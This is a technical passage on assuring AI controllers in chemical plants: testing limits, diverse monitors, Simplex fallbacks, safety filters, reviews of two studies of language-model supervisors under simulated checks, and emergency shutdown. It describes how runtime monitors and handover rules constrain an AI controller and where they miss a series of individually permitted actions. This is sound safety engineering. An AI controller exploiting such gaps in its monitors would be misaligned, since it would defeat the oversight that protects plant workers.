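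Ten identical plants could collect the 300,000 hours in under three and a half years, but they would have to run the same model under similar conditions. If engineers train a policy separately for each site, each site runs a different policy.

If a controller passes all n of n pass-or-fail tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Alhazmi's best language-model setting kept the simulated plant within its limits in all 39 episodes, which gives a bound of 7.4%. That perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of one episode in fourteen. The bound applies only to episodes like those 39 and assumes that they were independent, although some differed only in their measurement noise.

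Records from industry would help, but few exist. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for the Norwegian offshore regulator, write that the regulator has little statistical data from experience with AI, and that companies do not report and investigate AI incidents as they do other incidents.

### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Two papers from the early 1990s set out how far such evidence can go. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start with an observer who has no prior knowledge of a program. After t₀ failure-free hours, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failure is

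t₀/(t₀ + t)

The program then has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. For the 35 days at Yokkaichi, this gives a 50% chance of another 35 days without failure and a 9% chance of a year without failure. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the kind of figure aviation rules demand, the observer would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure.

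A real observer knows something about the system before testing it. Littlewood and Strigini represent this knowledge as a prior belief, which the test results then update, but they show that the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. Someone who can test for only a thousand hours can conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours only if they already believed it, or nearly did, before testing.

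One possible source of such a belief is the developer's record. If the developer's last n products all met the target and the observer knows nothing else, the expected chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After two successful controllers out of two, that chance is 75%, assuming the next plant resembles the earlier ones.

Debugging makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns, because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In one command-and-control system, the mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 time units between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose much faster, from 6,380 to 74,364 units. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which is a common concern with retraining too.

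*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, reaches the same conclusion by calculating how long testing would take. They consider a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. Observing a single failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Extrapolating from the faults already found does not make testing practical either. For one program, the trend suggested that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

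Part of this argument does not apply to process plants. A plant's controller needs a dangerous failure rate no higher than perhaps 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is far easier to show than 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁰. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time, and plants are slow. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than the plant can cover 300,000 hours of operation in under two weeks.

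The result would be a failure rate for the simulated plant, though, and would reflect all the simulator's errors. Disturbances would also have to occur as often in the simulation as they do in reality, so runs from a search for the worst disturbance don't count towards the 300,000 hours.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4, even though it also states that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

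### Starting from a partial belief

If the result depends mostly on the prior belief, an assessor can use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only beliefs that the assessor can defend, such as "90% sure that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴". The method then uses the prior that gives the worst prediction among all those that fit these beliefs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gave an early version of the idea.

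Assuming less about how likely software is to fail can greatly increase the testing required. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers protection software that must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. An assessor who treats every failure probability as equally likely before testing needs to see 4,602 failure-free demands. An assessor who specifies only how likely the failure probability is to fall in each of three broad ranges needs 46,861. If the software fails once during testing, the required totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320 demands, respectively.

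The method is useful when the assessor has good reason to think that the software may contain no faults. Suppose the assessor assigns a 90% probability to the software being fault-free and admits complete ignorance about the other 10%. After 1,000 failure-free demands, Salako and Muhammad's formula gives a worst-case failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁵ for the next demand. The assessor with the flat prior gets 10⁻³ from the same test.

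For a short, fixed program, 90% may be a reasonable figure. It seems hard to justify for a neural network that engineers trained by trial and error, since even its designers can't list what it does. With beliefs this sparse, a single failure also reduces the worst-case chance of correct operation to zero. Salako and Muhammad deal with on-demand software, not a controller that runs all the time. They warn that even slight dependence between demands can change the result considerably, and the demands in a plant upset are rarely independent.

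### A simple monitor that may be free of faults

The belief that software has no faults is easier to defend for a small device next to the controller than for the controller itself. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed this idea from the protection system of the British nuclear plant Sizewell B. Its primary system ran about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly call it perfect, and its probability of failure on demand was required to be no higher than 10⁻³. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system could shut down the reactor.

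Engineers normally can't multiply the failure probabilities of two such channels. Some demands are harder than others, so a demand that defeats channel A is more likely than average to defeat channel B. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by asking a different question about B, namely whether it contains any dangerous design fault at all. If it is perfect in this sense, the pair never fails. If it is imperfect, they assume the worst, that B fails every time A does. The pair can then fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, and since B's perfection does not vary from one demand to the next, the probabilities multiply:

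P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

Here pA is the probability that A fails on a demand, and pB is the probability that B is imperfect. The assessor knows neither exactly, and a shared misunderstanding, such as a wrong pressure limit in both specifications, would make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C, which they suggest setting to 10⁻⁵, for faults common to both channels. With pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 0.01, the total C + pA × pB is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁵. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 150,000 failure-free demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the argument to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

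The paper also applies the reasoning to a complex channel with a simple monitor, as on some aircraft, which is closer to the case of an AI controller. Suppose a controller has run for four years without a dangerous failure, so its rate of such failures is probably below 0.75 a year. A simple pressure trip protects the plant, and assessors give a 1% chance that the trip has a design fault. Hardware faults, which Littlewood and Rushby leave out, add 0.0044, the figure for a single channel tested yearly. The rate of unstopped failures is then at most about 0.75 × 0.0144 = 0.011 a year, or one in 93 years. Four years of records could not support that figure for the controller alone.

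The result depends on what the monitor measures. A monitor is perfect in this sense only if it never lets the hazard through, and meeting its own specification does not guarantee that. A pressure trip measures the hazard directly. A program that compares valve commands with fixed limits can be free of coding errors and still be imperfect, if some permitted combination of commands overpressures the vessel. If the trip and the controller share a pressure transmitter, C is no longer anywhere near 10⁻⁵. If the monitor is itself a neural network, nobody can credibly claim that it may be free of faults, so the assessor again has two fallible channels whose failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied.

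## Checking each action and handing over to a simpler controller

A pressure trip protects a plant by stopping it. Engineers can add a program that intervenes before the trip is needed. The program checks each action the AI controller proposes and hands control of the valves to a simpler controller if the action is too risky. The plant keeps running, and the shutdown system is triggered less often.

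### The Simplex architecture

Many of these devices follow the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing new controllers and updating old ones on running systems. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as an architecture for process control, although many published examples are robots, cars and aircraft.

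Simplex has three components. The AI controller runs the plant most of the time, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. The fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. A decision module chooses between them in every control cycle:

1. The AI controller reads the sensors and proposes a valve movement.
2. The decision module predicts the state in which that movement would leave the plant.
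3. It tests whether the fallback controller could still keep the plant within its limits from that state.
4. If so, the AI controller's command goes to the valve. If not, the fallback controller takes over.

The fallback can run the plant poorly, wasting steam or making off-grade product, as long as it stays within the limits. At a plant like Yokkaichi, where ordinary control loops could not run two of the valves properly, a crude program that cut the feed and set both valves to fixed positions might be good enough, though engineers would have to show that it was.

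Simplex protects mainly against wrong commands from the AI controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the fallback and the decision module must both run in every cycle, so a fault that crashes their shared operating system removes the protection. They therefore need hardware that the AI controller cannot crash. A stuck valve is also a problem, because the fallback has to use the same valve.

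### When the fallback must take over

A plant can be within all its limits when it is already too late to keep it there. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer brake in time. The paper distinguishes allowed states, which break no limit now, from safe states, where a given controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. Which states are safe depends on the fallback controller and its equipment, so a faster shut-off valve makes more states safe.

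The decision module has to switch while the plant is still in a safe state. It makes a decision only once per interval Δ, so it has to look at least one interval ahead. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, set out the rule precisely. Suppose the AI controller runs the plant for time Δ and the fallback then runs it for time T. The AI controller may act only if the predicted plant

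- stays within every limit for the whole time Δ + T, and
- ends in a region where the fallback can hold it indefinitely.

If the AI controller's action passes, the fallback will still be able to recover the plant at the next check. If the next action fails, the fallback takes over from that recoverable state. Because this holds at every check, the fallback can always recover the plant, provided it could at the start and the prediction is correct each time.

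The rule needs a margin because predictions are never exactly correct. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to allow for the interval Δ between checks, which is to shrink the safe region by the plant's fastest possible rate of change multiplied by Δ. Errors in the model and the sensors need a further margin.

### A tank that must not overfill

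Take a tank with a high-level limit of 300 cm and a steady outflow. The level is rising at r cm per minute, and an inlet valve moving at full speed changes this fill rate by a = 2 cm/min every minute. (All the figures are assumed.) If the fallback starts to close the valve now, the level stops rising after r/a minutes, by which time it has gone up by

r²/(2a)

At 10 cm/min this is 100/4 = 25 cm. A tank at 280 cm and filling at this rate is within its limit but will exceed it whatever the fallback does.

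The decision module acts once a minute. In the worst case, the AI controller opens the valve at full speed for the whole minute between decisions. In that time the level rises by 11 cm and the fill rate reaches 12 cm/min. The level then rises another 144/4 = 36 cm before the fallback stops it, for a total of 47 cm.

Now allow for model error. If the valve may close 20% more slowly than the model predicts, a falls to 1.6 and the 36 cm becomes 45 cm. If the level gauge may read 2 cm low, the total is 11 + 45 + 2 = 58 cm, and the fallback has to take over above 242 cm. The same calculation gives these switching levels:

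| Fill rate now | Rise in the next minute | Rise while the fallback closes the valve | Gauge error | Switch above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm/min | 3 cm | 5 cm | 2 cm | 290 cm |
| 6 cm/min | 7 cm | 20 cm | 2 cm | 271 cm |
| 10 cm/min | 11 cm | 45 cm | 2 cm | 242 cm |

A switching rule based on the level alone would have to switch at 242 cm for every fill rate up to 10 cm/min, so the AI controller would lose almost half a metre of usable tank when the level was rising slowly.

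The decision module can leave the AI controller in charge for longer if it checks the actual command instead of assuming the worst one. At 10 cm/min, the AI controller can stay in charge up to about 257 cm if it proposes to leave the valve where it is, and up to about 267 cm if it is already closing the valve at full speed.

A short formula is enough to define the safe states of one tank, but nobody is likely to find one for the Tennessee Eastman simulator, which has 50 state variables. The usual alternative is to simulate the fallback from the predicted state at every check. Hobbs and colleagues note that this is generally feasible, but the longer the simulated recovery, the more sensitive it is to noise and model error. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance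 proof that the fallback is safe, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. The system then depends entirely on the checks and the model they use.

### Filters, shields and barrier functions

Simplex either accepts a command or replaces the controller, whereas a safety filter changes the command only as much as needed to keep the plant safe. For example, if the AI controller commands a valve to open at full speed, the filter might reduce the speed to a quarter of that. In reinforcement learning, a safety filter is often called a shield, especially if it also restricts the policy's actions during training.

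Many filters use a barrier function b, a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. At the edge, b must not decrease, or the plant would leave the region. The barrier condition extends this requirement inwards:

db/dt + γ·b ≥ 0

Far from the edge, b is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. The constant γ sets how early the filter begins to intervene. Of all the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the AI controller's command u_AI:

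minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to db/dt + γ·b ≥ 0 and the valve's own limits

This is a quadratic program, which a computer can usually solve within a control cycle. Kim and colleagues say the main difficulty is finding a suitable b, because valves and motors have limited power.

For the tank, a suitable b is the room that would remain if the valve began to close at once. With the cautious valve speed and the gauge error, and with L for the level in centimetres,

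b = 298 − L − r²/3.2

If v is the change in fill rate per minute, then db/dt = −r − r·v/1.6, and the condition becomes

v ≤ 1.6·(γ·b/r − 1)

Take γ = 0.5 per minute and a fill rate of 10 cm/min, and suppose the AI controller always asks to open the valve at full speed, which is v = +2. A filter that recalculates continuously and the Simplex rule above then send the following commands to the valve:

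| Level | Filter | Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 230 cm | +1.3 | +2.0 (AI controller) |
| 240 cm | +0.5 | +2.0 (AI controller) |
| 250 cm | −0.3 | −2.0 (fallback) |
| 260 cm | −1.1 | −2.0 (fallback) |

The filter intervenes earlier and more gently than Simplex, which lets the AI controller operate the valve until 242 cm and then closes it as fast as possible.

Specialists disagree about which method causes chatter, the rapid changes of command that wear out valves. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and say that barrier-based filters avoid it. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, say that filters introduce chatter, and that the weakness of Simplex is that its fallback's proven safe region is too small. The answer probably depends on the plant and on how often the device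 recalculates, so engineers would need to test either method on their own valves.

Both methods can also be too cautious. A check that requires a fallback to be available within one interval may block an AI controller that would have been safe. Kim and colleagues compared two such checks with a third, called gatekeeper, which searches for the longest time the AI controller can run before a successful handover. In a simulated corridor with a moving obstacle, the robot's main controller ran 87.5% of the time under gatekeeper, and the robot reached its goal. Under the other two checks, the main controller ran 55.3% and 28.8% of the time, and the robot did not reach its goal.

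Gatekeeper's extra freedom means that during the approved period there may be moments when an immediate handover would fail, for instance halfway through a change from one product to another. At those moments the plant's safety depends on the AI controller behaving as predicted, which Simplex was designed not to rely on.

### Handing over and handing back

A sudden change of controller can disturb the plant. Suppose the AI controller is holding a tank's inlet valve 60% open when a PID loop takes over. The level is 5 cm above its setpoint, so the loop's proportional term contributes −10%. If the integral term still holds an old value of 40%, the loop's output is 30%, and the valve jumps from 60% to 30% open.

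To prevent this, the idle loop can track the valve. While the AI controller is in charge, the loop continually sets its integral term to

I = u_now − Kp·e

Here that is 60 + 10 = 70%, so the loop's first output is 60% and the valve doesn't move. From then on the loop corrects the level at its normal pace. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

Bumpless transfer suits planned handovers, such as taking the AI controller out of service for maintenance. In an emergency the valve has to move quickly, and any delay to smooth the handover reduces the margin. At 10 cm/min, each minute before the tank's valve starts to close uses up another 10 cm. One compromise is to begin mixing in the fallback's command before the switching limit is reached. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) blends the learned and fallback actions in this way instead of switching abruptly.

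The system also needs a rule for when the AI controller can resume control. If it resumed as soon as the tank passed the check, it might open the valve again and fail the check a minute later, and control would keep switching between the two controllers. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a larger margin for return than for takeover, for instance by handing back control only when the level is 30 cm below the switching level. They can also latch the fallback controller so that it stays in control until a set time has passed, the plant has reached a specified state or an operator has released it. After an unexplained failure, requiring an operator's release is the more careful choice.

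The best evidence that automatic takeover works in service comes from aviation, where the system takes over from a human pilot instead of an AI controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has flown on F-16 fighters since late 2014. It predicts the aircraft's recovery path and takes over if the path would come too close to the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn and the aircraft went into a dive. The system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

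According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for fighter jets ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said a single needless takeover would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers measured when pilots would pull up on their own, and set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. A chemical plant has the same problem on a longer timescale, because operators may switch off a decision module that keeps taking over from a properly working AI controller.

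### A language-model supervisor under a six-hour check

Two single-author preprints from the summer of 2026 test checks of this kind on language models that supervise a chemical process in a simulated plant.

In Alhazmi's study of the Tennessee Eastman plant, the model can adjust nine setpoints, each with a permitted range, a maximum step and a minimum time between changes. It can activate two ready-made functions, one that corrects the reactant mixture and one that cuts production near a limit. It can also run four approved procedures, including production cuts of 25% and 50%. The software calls the model at most 12 times per episode, at least 15 minutes apart.

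After the fixed limits comes the simulated check. It runs the plant forward for six hours twice, once with the proposed action and once without, and vetoes the action if

- the plant trips with the action but not without it,
- the action brings a trip forward by more than six minutes, or
- the action cuts a pressure or temperature margin below its minimum by more than inaction would.

This is a weaker requirement than the Simplex rule, because it compares the action with doing nothing rather than with a working fallback. If the plant is heading for a trip anyway, an action that leads to the same trip at the same time can pass. When the program finally rejects a proposal, the ordinary loops carry on, and in the five severe scenarios those loops trip the plant. The conventional controller with extra logic, which never tripped the plant, would have been a natural fallback.

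The test had 13 scenarios, each run three times. Five were the severe ones, five needed no action, and three required the plant to make a different grade of product that the ordinary loops could not reach. A run counted as a success if the plant was still operating within its limits after 48 hours.

| Controller | Successes out of 39 | Proposals rejected by fixed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loops only | 24 | – |
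| Conventional controller with extra logic | 39 | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 27 |

The improvement from 24 to 39 is large and unlikely to be chance, although 39 successes are still consistent with a failure rate of several per cent. It is weaker evidence for the value of a language model, because a fixed table of rules, given the same information and the same menu, also kept the plant within its limits. Alhazmi accepts this and argues that the model's advantage is in diagnosis. The model named the true cause in all 15 severe episodes, while the rule table did so in 2. The scoring was generous, because a diagnosis counted as correct if the model gave it at any point in the episode. The model also ran the plant cautiously, feeding about 19% less reactant than the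 conventional controller in the severe episodes.

### Did the checks matter?

Alhazmi reran the best setting, Sonnet-5 at high effort, first without the simulated check and then without any checks. The plant stayed within its limits in all 39 episodes both times. He concludes that the good results came from the model's own decisions and not from the checks removing its mistakes.

That conclusion is reasonable for this setting. But the reruns provide very little evidence about whether the checks would stop a bad action, because the checks had almost nothing to stop. In the main campaign, the simulated check vetoed no proposals, so removing it could hardly have changed the outcome. The fixed limits rejected three proposals, all at or just beyond a limit. The model also kept its own access to the simulator in both reruns, so it could still try out an action before proposing it.

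A better test would use GLM-5.2, which had nine times as many rejections, or run the checks on actions that engineers know to be dangerous. Without such a test, this study gives a company no basis for claiming that the simulated check reduces demands by any particular amount.

The three trips among the 156 supervised episodes are more informative, because the program had approved every action that led to them. One followed from the misdiagnosis at low reasoning effort. The other two, both with GLM-5.2, developed over a series of individually permissible actions. In one, the model mistook a harmless disturbance for a compound fault and kept intervening until the stripper ran empty. Models acted without need in 42 of 60 episodes, and this was the only one in which doing so caused harm. In the other GLM-5.2 trip, the model correctly identified a change in the feed mixture and switched on the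 right protection, but then wrongly changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed. Its corrections for that supposed fault filled the stripper to the limit.

Checking actions one at a time can miss such a series, particularly if the simulator used for the check does not include the true disturbance. Alhazmi suggests checking the whole sequence of events as it develops. A simple version might limit the total movement of all setpoints over a day, or hand over to the conventional controller if the margins are still shrinking after the model has changed its diagnosis.

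### A distillation column with nine constraints

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a different process, a simulated 40-stage distillation column that separates two substances. Every five minutes, a language model, mainly DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sets target compositions for the top and bottom products. Linear model predictive control, a common form of APC, then adjusts the flows.

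A check copies the current state of the simulated column and runs the copy forward for 30 minutes under the proposed targets. It tests nine constraints, which cover the purity of both products, the liquid held in the condenser and the reboiler, the range of the valves, and whether compositions and flows are physically possible. If the copy breaks a constraint, the program blocks the proposal and uses the last targets it accepted.

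Without this check, the language model's performance depended heavily on the task. Rosenthal measured error as the accumulated gap between the actual and specified composition. When the column started far from its normal conditions and had to reach the specification, the model's error was about 0.36 times that of predictive control alone. When the column was already on specification and the feed changed, the model's error was about 10 times that of predictive control alone, with a confidence interval extending up to 16 times. When the model was placed above plain PID loops, its errors were larger than those of the PID loops alone after every feed disturbance tested.

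The favourable figure may overstate the language model's performance if it covers mostly the runs that survived, since roughly 416 of the 800 runs in that half of the test collapsed. The competing controller also used a fixed linear model, which works poorly far from normal conditions, so a nonlinear controller might have matched the language model. The evidence for poor disturbance rejection seems stronger, since a second language model was also worse than predictive control at this, by a factor of about 1.7 to 2. Rosenthal recommends ordinary predictive control for steady operation and a language model, with the check, only for larger changes of plan.

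The check was most useful when the model began to treat the drifting composition as its new target, which happened in 6 of 10 runs after a 20% rise in feed. The check reduced the median error from 6.40 to 0.49 but did not bring the column back to specification within the hour in any of these runs. The early steps of the drift had all passed well within the nine constraints, so when the program blocked a proposal, the last accepted target had already drifted too. A Simplex fallback with its own specification would not have inherited this drift.

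Adding one sentence to the model's instructions, telling it to hold the specification, fixed the cause of the failures and worked better than checking the actions. Failures fell from 6 in 10 to none, and the median error fell to 0.13.

### What 534 of 590 interventions had in common

In the main test of the check, the program examined 1,839 proposals and blocked 590, 534 of them for the same reason. The top product's target purity and upper safety limit were both 99%. After many disturbances, the predictive controller settled above the target by up to 0.063 percentage points, and the check counted this as a violation.

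Rosenthal also sorts the same 590 blocks by their effect:

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced an off-specification proposal with the specification | 318 |
| Replaced the specification with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, because there was no accepted target to use | 51 |

The paper describes the 318 as corrections of actively harmful proposals, but they overlap with the 534, because the two groups add up to more than the 590 blocks. The other 56 blocks had a different trigger, and one of those ended a run, so at most 55 of the 318 corrections could have had another cause. At least 263 therefore came from the specification's position on the limit.

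In those 263 or more cases, the program replaced a poor proposal, but it would have blocked a good one too. We can tell because in the 221 blocks that changed nothing, the model had proposed the specification itself. The replacements reduced the error in two of the disturbance scenarios, but they are weak evidence that the check can tell a harmful action from a harmless one.

At one operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first proposal because the specification failed the check before any disturbance had begun. Rosenthal suggests moving the target slightly inside the limit, though he has not tested this. A target of 98.9% would probably be enough, given the size of the overshoot. The upper purity limit also may not belong among the safety constraints, since a product that is 0.06 points too pure poses little danger.

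The check's reported detection rate of 100% is not evidence of quality either, as Rosenthal acknowledges, because the same simulation determines both whether to block a proposal and whether the block was correct. This simulation is a copy of the simulated column, with exactly the same starting state and equations. A real plant has noisy sensors and an imperfect model, so the check would need an error margin like the one calculated for the tank, which would make it block more proposals.

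Ending a run when no accepted target exists is possible only in a simulation. A real column would be full of boiling liquid, and something would still have to control it.

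## What emergency shutdown does, and when stopping is itself dangerous

If neither the AI controller nor its fallback can keep a plant within its limits, the plant has to stop. A stopped plant may still contain hot, pressurised or reactive material, and both stopping and restarting can cause accidents.

### Four tests of the safe state

Lundteigen notes that a plant's safe state, which must be free of the hazard and possible to maintain, determines the safe state of each device. For example, a feed valve's safe state is closed if the plant is safe once the feed stops, while a cooling valve's safe state is open if the plant needs flowing cooling water to stay safe.

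A storage tank easily reaches a safe state. Once the inlet valve closes, the level stops rising and stays there without power. But even a vessel at rest can become dangerous. In 2002, a distillation column in Mississippi exploded five weeks after it was shut down, according to the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents. Staff thought the column was isolated, but steam leaking through manual valves heated 1,200 gallons of a dye ingredient left inside until it decomposed. A safe state therefore needs a stated duration and a list of what must stay closed or keep running.

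In an exothermic reactor, closing the feed valve leaves unreacted material inside. Suppose a 5,000 kg batch at 120 °C contains 500 kg of unreacted feed that releases 1,000 kJ/kg, and the batch has a heat capacity of 2 kJ/kg per degree. If cooling fails, the temperature still rises by 500 × 1,000 / (5,000 × 2) = 50 °C, to 170 °C. If the contents decompose at 175 °C, closing the valve is enough only while less than 550 kg of feed remains unreacted. Above that, the plant needs emergency cooling or an inhibitor, a chemical that stops the reaction. HSE warns that these active measures depend heavily on utilities such as power and water. For some reactions, according to Lundteigen, the safest course is to let the reaction finish.

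A compressor is safe when it is at rest with no trapped pressure, but getting there takes several actions. A recycle valve has to open to keep high-pressure gas from flowing back through the machine as it slows, and the bearings need oil until the shaft stops. Cutting all power at once could stop the oil pump while the shaft is still turning.

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops. By a standard approximation, one hour after shutdown, a 3,000 MW reactor that has run for a year still gives off about 32 MW, enough to boil away 50 tonnes of water an hour. The reactor is therefore safe only while cooling continues.

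### Five responses on the example plant

The mildest response is to switch off the AI controller and leave the plant running. On the Tennessee Eastman plant, if the AI controller only writes setpoints, the ordinary loops keep running, but engineers must decide whether the loops keep its last setpoints or return to standard ones. Switching off the AI controller can cause a trip, as it would in Alhazmi's five severe scenarios, because the loops alone cannot handle them. If the AI controller moves the valves itself, a fallback controller has to take over.

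Holding the last setpoints is often a cautious choice, because the control loops still respond to disturbances. But holding valve positions removes the feedback that keeps an unstable plant within its limits, so it can cover a few seconds of lost signal but is not a safe state.

An orderly ramp-down reduces feed, heating and cooling together, over minutes or hours, to a lower rate or a full stop. It suits hazards that develop slowly. In the simulation in *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017), for example, the plant lost one of its feed gases and shut down more than seven hours later because the stripper level was too low.

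Tripping the reactor closes its feed valves within seconds. The reactions turn gas into liquid, so the pressure should fall as long as the reactor is cooled. But the separator and stripper lose their inflow, and their liquid levels fall if the outlet valves stay open. Each neighbouring unit therefore needs its own planned response.

Plant-wide emergency shutdown with depressurising closes every feed, cuts the main power and sends the gas to a flare, which removes much of the fuel for a fire or explosion. A common design target is to bring a vessel in a fire down to half its design pressure within 15 minutes. The shutdown also loads the flare heavily, chills the steel as the gas expands, and leaves any cooling pumps that must keep running dependent on backup power. Offshore platforms divide emergency shutdown into levels, and according to Lundteigen each level activates all those below it,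 so a false alarm at the top level stops everything.

### One trip, second by second

Suppose the condenser fails and the reactor pressure rises from 2,700 kPa gauge at 5 kPa per second. The trip limit is 3,000 kPa, and the vessel may rupture at 3,300 kPa. The process safety time is then 600/5 = 120 seconds. For simplicity, treat the feeds as one pipe with one shutdown valve. (Apart from the normal pressure and the trip limit, the figures are assumed.)

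| Step | Time taken | Total | Pressure, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure reaches the trip limit | 60 s | 60 s | 3,000 kPa |
| First transmitter registers it | 2 s | 62 s | 3,010 kPa |
| Second transmitter agrees (2oo3 voting) | 1 s | 63 s | 3,015 kPa |
| Logic solver cuts power to the valve's solenoid | 1 s | 64 s | 3,020 kPa |
| Valve closes | 12 s | 76 s | 3,080 kPa |
| Pressure stops rising as the remaining feed reacts | 20 s | 96 s | 3,180 kPa |

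That leaves 24 seconds to spare. The valve takes 12 seconds to close, three times as long as the transmitters and logic solver together. If wear slowed it to 40 seconds, it would still close in every test, but in an emergency it would close too late to prevent the rupture. A proof test therefore has to time the valve as well as check that it closes.

An AI controller can reduce this time in two ways. If it runs the reactor at 2,850 kPa, the pressure reaches the trip limit in 30 seconds instead of 60. The trip still has 60 seconds to work, but alarms, operators and the fallback controller have lost half their time. If the AI controller raises production enough to make the pressure climb at 10 kPa per second, only 30 seconds remain after the trip limit, and the trip needs about 36 seconds. The vessel could then rupture even though every component worked. The probability of failure on demand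 does not account for this, so engineers should recalculate the time budget whenever the controller's permitted production range changes.

### De-energise to trip, and the stop categories

Most shutdown valves need power to stay open. An energised solenoid lets air into the actuator, and the air holds the valve open against a spring. To trip the plant, the logic solver cuts the current, the air escapes and the spring closes the valve. In this design, called de-energise-to-trip, a cut wire, a power failure or a loss of air also closes the valve, so these faults stop the plant instead of disabling its protection.

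Lundteigen notes that fail-safe devices can cause more spurious trips. The spring in a fail-safe valve also can't free a seized stem. An emergency cooling pump can't start without energy, so active measures like this need batteries, stored air or another reserve.

Machinery engineers use three stop categories, set out in the standard IEC 60204-1:

- Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts immediately.
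- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop with the power on, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. In a process plant, a compressor trip resembles category 0, a ramp-down followed by isolation resembles category 1, and standby resembles category 2. The categories don't cover the chemicals, which may keep reacting after every machine has stopped. If an AI controller carries out the controlled part of a category 1 stop, an independent timer should cut the power when the allotted time runs out, even if the controller hasn't finished.

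### "When in doubt, shut down"

The argument for stopping a plant whenever there is serious doubt about its AI controller is that a needless shutdown loses some production, while failing to stop a dangerous plant may kill people. Lundteigen gives shutdown as the typical safe state for oil and gas facilities, because many of their hazards escalate quickly.

The rule depends on a shutdown causing nothing worse than lost production. According to the CSB's digest, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored body, found that incidents occur five times more often during startup than in normal operation. AIChE's *Be Smart* (2020) repeats the figure, but the centre belongs to AIChE, so this adds little independent confirmation. The underlying data date from 1992 or earlier. The digest also cites a 2010 study that found half of refinery incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns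 and other infrequent events.

"Five times more often" could refer to the risk per hour or to the total number of incidents. Take a plant that spends one week a year starting up. If the hourly risk is five times normal, startups account for about 9% of its incidents. If startups produce five times as many incidents in total, the hourly risk is about 250 times normal. The digest also says that most incidents occur during startup, which fits only the second reading. CSB (2005) reports that three of the 38 significant incidents the agency had investigated since 1998 were catastrophic accidents during startup of continuous equipment, which killed 22 people. Those three accidents were 8% of the cases, but the agency selects what it investigates, so the share is a poor measure of the risk per hour.

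These figures may also overstate the danger of restarting after a brief spurious trip, because many startups follow long outages in which workers have opened and altered equipment. But restarting after a short stop can still be dangerous. The French accident database ARIA records a polyethylene unit that apparently tripped at 12:45. Staff restarted the main compressor at 13:50, a disc broke as the pressure rose, and the escaping gas caught fire.

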